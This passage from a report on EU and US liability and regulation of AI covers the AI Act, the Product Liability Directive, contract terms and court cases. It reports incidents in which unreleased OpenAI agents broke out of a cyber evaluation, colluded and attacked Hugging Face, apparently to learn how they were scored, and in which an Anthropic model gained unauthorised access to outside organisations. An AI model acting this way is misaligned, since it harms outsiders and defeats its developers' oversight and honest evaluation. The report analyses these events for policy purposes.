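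Virkkunen's answer doesn't fully meet Schnurr's objection. The rules on general-purpose models may well require a developer to reduce the risk that its agents attack computer systems, but they don't settle whether the retailer or the assistant's provider had to check for bias in the ranking of applicants.

Duties tied to an agent's permissions might work better than duties tied to its purpose. Whoever gave an agent access to job applications would have to log what it did with them, set limits and be able to withdraw the access. The OCC's framework for bank examiners similarly matches controls to the consequences of failure. Permission-based duties would still leave a gap, because withdrawing access doesn't cancel interviews the agent has already arranged.

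### The break-in at Hugging Face

A developer that uses its own model is also its deployer, and the people at risk may be outsiders. In July 2026, Hugging Face reported a security incident. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the following week that its unreleased models had caused the incident while it was evaluating their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

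METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is also an extreme case of agents acting outside any intended purpose.

OpenAI was the developer and, because it was running the agents for its own purposes, in practice also the deployer. It had the models and the agents' records, and it could stop the agents. Hugging Face, the injured party, could see the intrusion into its own systems, but it had no instructions to follow, no overseer to appoint and no way to switch the agents off.

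Anthropic had similar incidents that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In such cases there is no separate deployer to notice what the developer has missed. The EU's Code of Practice is meant to make up for this by dividing the work within the company. Signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. People outside the team that runs an evaluation could then check it too. But all these people may work for the same employer, and the Code gives an organisation like Hugging Face no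 role in the arrangement.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use and testing

The Act is unclear about whether it applies to a model that only its developer uses. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and leans towards including most internal use, though he regards the question as open.

His main argument for including it has three steps:

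1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A model needs tools, computing power and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, and a model combined with these is an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties on general-purpose models then apply too.

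Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal use of systems built on narrow models but not its internal use of more capable and potentially more dangerous ones.

The third step depends on a recital, which can help interpret a law but can't override its articles. Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for systems; for general-purpose models it refers to "placing on the market". Most people would not say that a company had put a model on the market by letting its own staff use it. Pistillo acknowledges this difficulty, though he notes that the Commission's guidelines list using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

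Two exemptions limit the argument further. One, in Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because the recitals treat product-oriented research separately. He judges what qualifies by the scale and purpose of the research, two criteria he borrows from EU chemicals law. A small model built to study how neural networks work would probably be exempt, while one that a company uses to improve its next product would not.

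Neither criterion is reliable. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as Pistillo concedes with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, and basic AI research can end up in a product.

Article 2(8) matters more for the Hugging Face case. It excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models, so even on Pistillo's reading they could fall outside the Act. That might depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the same models in their work, and whether any did so in the EU.

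This exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. The attack reached the real world, but an evaluation that was meant to stay isolated fits that definition poorly. The wording could therefore give a developer that planned a careful trial with real users more duties than one whose test escaped by accident, which would be strange.

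The Commission may also be able to act under the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Code of Practice applies to a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both companies were testing at the time.

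The duty to report incidents raises a similar problem. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be. When only the developer has the records, that doubt also affects whether anyone else learns what happened.

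### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The developers' duties had already applied for a year, but before that date the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

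OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Commission asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, and whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

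On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its independent scientific panel. According to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the experts discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company and was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc reports that it could open them in December or January, and that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to decide whether to rely on the companies' duties for models they had already released or to argue that the Act covers the tests themselves.

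## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so they would not compensate Hugging Face for the break-in or a patient whose deterioration the ward alarm missed. Injured parties have to claim damages, and the EU's rules for doing so are about to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products that companies market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording started one day later, which would have left products launched on 9 December outside both laws, but a correction published in May 2026 fixed this.

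### Software as a product

Manufacturers are strictly liable under the Directive. The injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software.

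The ward alarm's vendor is therefore a manufacturer. The general-purpose model inside the alarm is probably a component, even if another company hosts it, because the Directive treats a digital service as a component when the product cannot work without it. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the alarm defective. If either company is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too, which gives the patient someone to sue in Europe.

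A hospital that only uses the alarm is not liable under the Directive. It counts as a manufacturer if it develops an alarm for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one it bought, outside the vendor's control, and then puts it into service. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product-safety law, which for AI presumably means the AI Act's test. A hospital that retrained the alarm without the vendor's agreement could owe patients compensation under strict liability.

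The hospital can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product its change did not affect. This defence suits a machine with separate parts, but retraining can alter every weight in a neural network. The hospital might therefore have to compare how the model behaves before and after retraining to show that the fault was already there.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. Only people can claim, not companies. The Directive does not cover financial loss on its own, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may. It would therefore not help the job applicant with the career break, a borrower excluded by a faulty credit score, or Hugging Face.

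### Updates after sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. The Directive doesn't require it to issue them, but it may have to pay for the harm if it doesn't. If the hospital fails to install a safety update, the manufacturer isn't liable for the missing update.

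A manufacturer's control also covers third-party updates that it authorises or consents to, which matters for a vendor that builds on a hosted model. If the vendor's contract lets the model's developer replace the model at any time, a court could well find that the vendor consented to a replacement that made the alarm worse. Using a fixed, dated version of the model would reduce this risk.

When a manufacturer substantially updates a product, the product also counts as new from that day. An alarm sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update in 2027.

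### Proving a defect without seeing inside

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. The ward alarm is clearly such a product. But missing one patient may not be enough to make it defective, because an alarm that catches 90 per cent of deteriorations misses one in ten even when it works as designed.

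The patient will usually need the vendor's evidence. Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the alarm was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The alarm breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a product that lacks the logging the law requires. The AI Act's own logging rule will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.
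- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the alarm was defective and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must also presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient doesn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand, either.

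A patient can therefore win without anyone tracing the model's computations. The vendor may rebut each presumption, but it will have less evidence to offer if it never looked for the fault. This gives developers a financial reason to examine their models that the AI Act does not provide. A judge may find a well-designed behavioural test easier to follow than a partial circuit diagram, so this incentive doesn't necessarily favour internal methods.

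A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not what the company knew. A vendor could hardly use this defence for the alarm's reliance on extra blood tests, since comparing pairs of patient records would have revealed it. The defence would be stronger for a fault that shows up only in research on a model's internals, because experts might disagree about whether the methods were reliable enough for their findings to count as knowledge.

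### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

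Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a delay could leave patients in some countries with only the older national rules.

National laws may also differ in ways that affect AI claims. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help patients there benefit from the presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that wording.

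### A missed deterioration on the ward

Suppose that in 2027 a vendor sells the ward alarm to a hospital in an EU country that has adopted the Directive. A patient develops an infection, receives treatment six hours late and suffers permanent kidney damage. The patient's claim depends on what caused the delay.

| | Fault in the alarm | Ignored alerts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The alarm stayed silent because no doctor had ordered extra blood tests | The alarm sounded in time, but a nurse dismissed it without checking the patient | The alarm sounded four hours late, and a nurse then dismissed it for two hours |
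| What the patient must prove | Defect, damage and causal link, with help from the presumptions | Negligence, damage and causal link under national law | The first set against the vendor, the second against the hospital |
| Who owes the patient | Vendor, and the model's developer if the model was defective | Hospital | Any of these parties for which the patient proves the claim |
| Who can recover from whom | Vendor and developer from each other | Hospital usually has no claim against the vendor | Vendor from the developer, and from the hospital if national law allows it |

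When the alarm is at fault, the difficult question may be whether an alert would have helped. Suppose 30 per cent of such patients suffer lasting harm if treatment is late (r₀) and 10 per cent if it is prompt (r₁). If prompt treatment never harms a patient who would otherwise have recovered, the chance that the delay caused an injured patient's harm is

(r₀ − r₁)/r₀ = (0.30 − 0.10)/0.30 ≈ 67 per cent.

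But the vendor could point out that nurses don't always respond to alerts. If they respond in time to a share *a* of alerts, the chance that the missing alert caused the harm is only a(r₀ − r₁)/r₀. With a = 0.7, it falls to 47 per cent. The Directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely", but a court that took it to mean more than half might reject the claim, so the hospital's poor record of responding to alerts could protect the vendor. The court might instead look at how the nurses on duty that night usually responded.

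If the alarm worked and a nurse ignored it, the patient has to rely on national medical negligence rules, without the Directive's help on evidence. The hospital's oversight records show who dismissed the alert and when. If they omit the reason, the hospital may struggle to defend a decision that was reasonable at the time.

The vendor might still be liable if its design led to the nurse's mistake. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by lack of concentration, and a warning in the instructions does not make a defective product safe. If only one alert in eight is correct, as at the Michigan hospital that tested Epic's sepsis model, the patient could argue that nurses will predictably stop responding to them. No court has yet applied the new rules to such an argument.

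When both failures contribute to the injury, the vendor owes the patient the full amount, because under Article 13 someone else's mistake does not reduce its liability. The patient can also sue the hospital but cannot collect twice for the same loss. The vendor must use national law to recover the hospital's share, because the Directive's right of recourse applies only between parties liable under the Directive.

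It may be harder for the vendor to recover its losses from the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the alarm's defect came from the vendor's design or from the vendor's instructions to the developer. It could argue that the model was safe for general use and that the vendor chose a poor way of using it to predict illness. To rebut this, the vendor would need evidence from the model's internals, which it may be unable to inspect. The Directive's disclosure rules help an injured claimant, but it is much less clear that they help one company in a dispute with another.

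### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a hospital had failed to monitor the alarm as instructed, a court could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the alarm to stay silent.

The proposal would have filled a gap, because the Product Liability Directive covers few deployers. It would have done little for a patient whose nurse ignored a working alarm, because its presumption did not cover harm caused by a decision a person made after receiving AI advice. National negligence law already covers these decisions.

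The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 about bringing it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

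Kokalari's answer addresses the number of rules but not compensation. The AI Act sets duties and fines but gives injured people no general right to damages. A better objection to a new law is that national courts can already hear negligence claims and the Product Liability Directive has not had time to work. But even if that Directive works well, it cannot compensate a company like Hugging Face.

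Support for new rules extends beyond the left. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, names the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law after the summer's incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

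### How contracts move the cost

Companies use three kinds of contract terms to decide who ultimately pays. A usage policy limits what the customer may do. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, which made the customer responsible for the human check. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

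Suppose the ward patient collects €300,000 from the vendor. Without any contract terms, national law would make the model's developer bear 50% of the loss, the vendor 20% and the hospital 30%. The vendor pays the developer €60,000 a year.

| Contract terms | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on liability | €150,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at one year's fees | €60,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
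| The same cap, and the hospital indemnifies the vendor against all claims | €60,000 | €0 | €240,000 |

In the last row, the hospital pays most of the cost of a fault it could not see or repair. The developer pays a fifth of the total, so it has less reason to look for such faults. The example assumes that a court would enforce these terms, but national law may not allow all of them. German law, for instance, does not let a party exclude in advance its liability for its own deliberate acts.

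The patient receives €300,000 in every row. Under Article 15, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A manufacturer may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component it uses, but the patient can still claim from both.

Contracts also can't transfer duties that the law places on a particular organisation. A hospital can hire the vendor to analyse its logs, but it remains responsible as the deployer under the AI Act. An indemnity doesn't help if the company that gave it can't pay.

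A developer that prohibits high-risk use of its model can avoid the AI Act's duty to cooperate with a customer that becomes a provider, but it may still be liable to a patient harmed by that use. Liability depends partly on whether the use was reasonably foreseeable. If the developer knew that many customers were using its general-purpose model in hospitals, a court might not accept that a prohibition in its terms made this use unforeseeable.

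Contracts matter most for harms that the Directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent. Someone who lost only money because of an agent's mistake could not claim under the Directive, so who bears the loss would depend on the contract and any consumer or banking law that overrides it.

### Rulings against companies that used AI

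Courts and tribunals have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their own AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

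The tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever had supplied the chatbot.

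In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, which matters because many companies rely on warnings to leave the checking to the user.

Google both develops the model and runs the search service, so the ruling does not show how a court would divide responsibility between two companies. The ruling may also not be final, since Schneier discusses what would follow "if" it holds. He estimates that Google could produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is presumably lower.

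The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. The court has not yet decided the case. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive would not cover harm to reputation alone, so such claims depend on other laws.

### Claims against the companies that build AI

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received no offers. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

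In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. US anti-discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. The judge held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished such software from a spreadsheet or email program that an employer uses to sort applications. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

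In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over from across the country could join. In July 2025 she included applicants whom employers had screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated, but they establish, for this case, that a vendor can't escape such a claim just because its customer makes the hiring decision. A vendor whose alarm only alerts a nurse is in a different position, since the nurse decides what to do.

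California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, and the case had only just begun at the start of December. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that OpenAI endangered the public. The state still has to prove these claims. Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the dispute will probably be about what precautions it owed outsiders rather than which company was in charge.

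### Liability law in the United States

A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is the argument that failed in the Air Canada case.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. A vendor could blame the hospital's nurses, and the hospital could blame the vendor's model, but neither could argue that the alarm acted on its own. In the OpenAI case, the law would leave open whether the company should have foreseen the attack. It is less clear how AB 316 applies when the plaintiff is the state, because the law refers to harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff".

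The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

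Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak to deal with harm caused by AI systems. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or who pays when an agent causes damage, since both the developer and the user shape its behaviour. Settling these questions through lawsuits could take years, and people would have to suffer harm first. The advantage of lawsuits is that judges would rule on real facts, while legislators would have to guess how a new technology might fail.

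Some members of Congress want clearer rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused. Two earlier Senate bills, both from 2025, would divide the cost in different ways.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill resembles the EU's approach but would keep more of the ordinary arguments about whether a company took reasonable care.

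The RISE Act would protect developers from many civil claims when professionals, such as doctors, use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

The exchange would give hospitals better information, but patients would then bring their claims mainly against the hospital and its doctors. This might be reasonable if the doctor ignored the developer's description of the fault. It would work badly for a fault that nobody had found, because the published information could not warn the doctor about it, and the developer would have less reason to keep looking for such faults.
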